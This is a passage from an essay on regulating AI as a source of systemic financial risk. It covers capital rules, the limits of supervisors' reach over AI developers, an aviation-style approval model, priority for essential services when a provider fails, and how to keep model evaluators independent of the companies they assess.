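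Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that existing policy tools will probably keep the financial system resilient as AI spreads, if regulators recalibrate them. For example, banks might need more capital to withstand cyberattacks and more cash to withstand faster runs. Supervisors could also demand extra capital from a bank that uses AI carelessly. The conclusion is narrow, because these changes help banks survive trouble that starts elsewhere. They add that the concentration of AI providers, the similarity of their models and the growth of cyberattacks may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". They based their view on developments up to autumn 2025.

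Financial supervisors have little authority over the companies that develop AI. The committee notes that even the EU's rules for critical technology suppliers cover only their cloud services, and don't address the systemic risk the suppliers create. Financial authorities can therefore tell a bank how to use a model, but can't tell the developer how carefully to test it. This gap had become more important by November 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that common technologies and providers were making the financial system more interconnected, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents.

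A developer's accounts record its debts but not the harm its models might do, so regulators cannot calculate a shortfall as they did for banks in 2009. This rules out copying capital requirements for AI, but not other kinds of regulation. Aviation authorities have no accounts that record the harm from future crashes either, but they approve aircraft designs before the aircraft enter service. Cecchetti and colleagues themselves compare AI with aircraft, and aviation is a better model than banking for regulating irreversible harm.

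A body meant to keep the whole world stable has a serious problem, because there is no agreement on which system it should protect. But stress tests, reserves of trained staff and exit plans can start with a single service, such as a country's hospitals.

AI also has no lender of last resort. Within hours, a central bank can create as much money as a sound bank needs, but nobody can build data centres that fast. Giving essential services priority could partly make up for this. In the earlier example of five equal providers running at 90% of capacity, the other four could absorb 44% of a failed provider's work. If hospitals and payment systems made up less than 44% of that work and had priority, they could all continue, as long as their software worked with the other models. This would not help if all five providers had the same fault.

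Regulators may also come to serve the industry they regulate. Danielsson and Uthemann consider macroprudential rules especially open to lobbying, because it is hard to justify spending money now to prevent a crisis that may be decades away. The Bank of England began its review of capital rules amid industry complaints that they were too tight. Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which gets its money from the American brokers it oversees. In AI, supervisors may also depend on the developers' own tools and assurances to understand the models. Cecchetti and colleagues compare this to the years before 2008, when banks often knew far more about their complex derivatives than supervisors did.

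Changing who appoints and pays the evaluators can reduce this danger. Before 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they sold, and an evaluator whose contract depends on the AI company is in a similar position. A government could instead assign the evaluators itself and pay them from a levy on all developers. It would then have to find people who understand the most advanced models and don't expect to work for the companies that make them.
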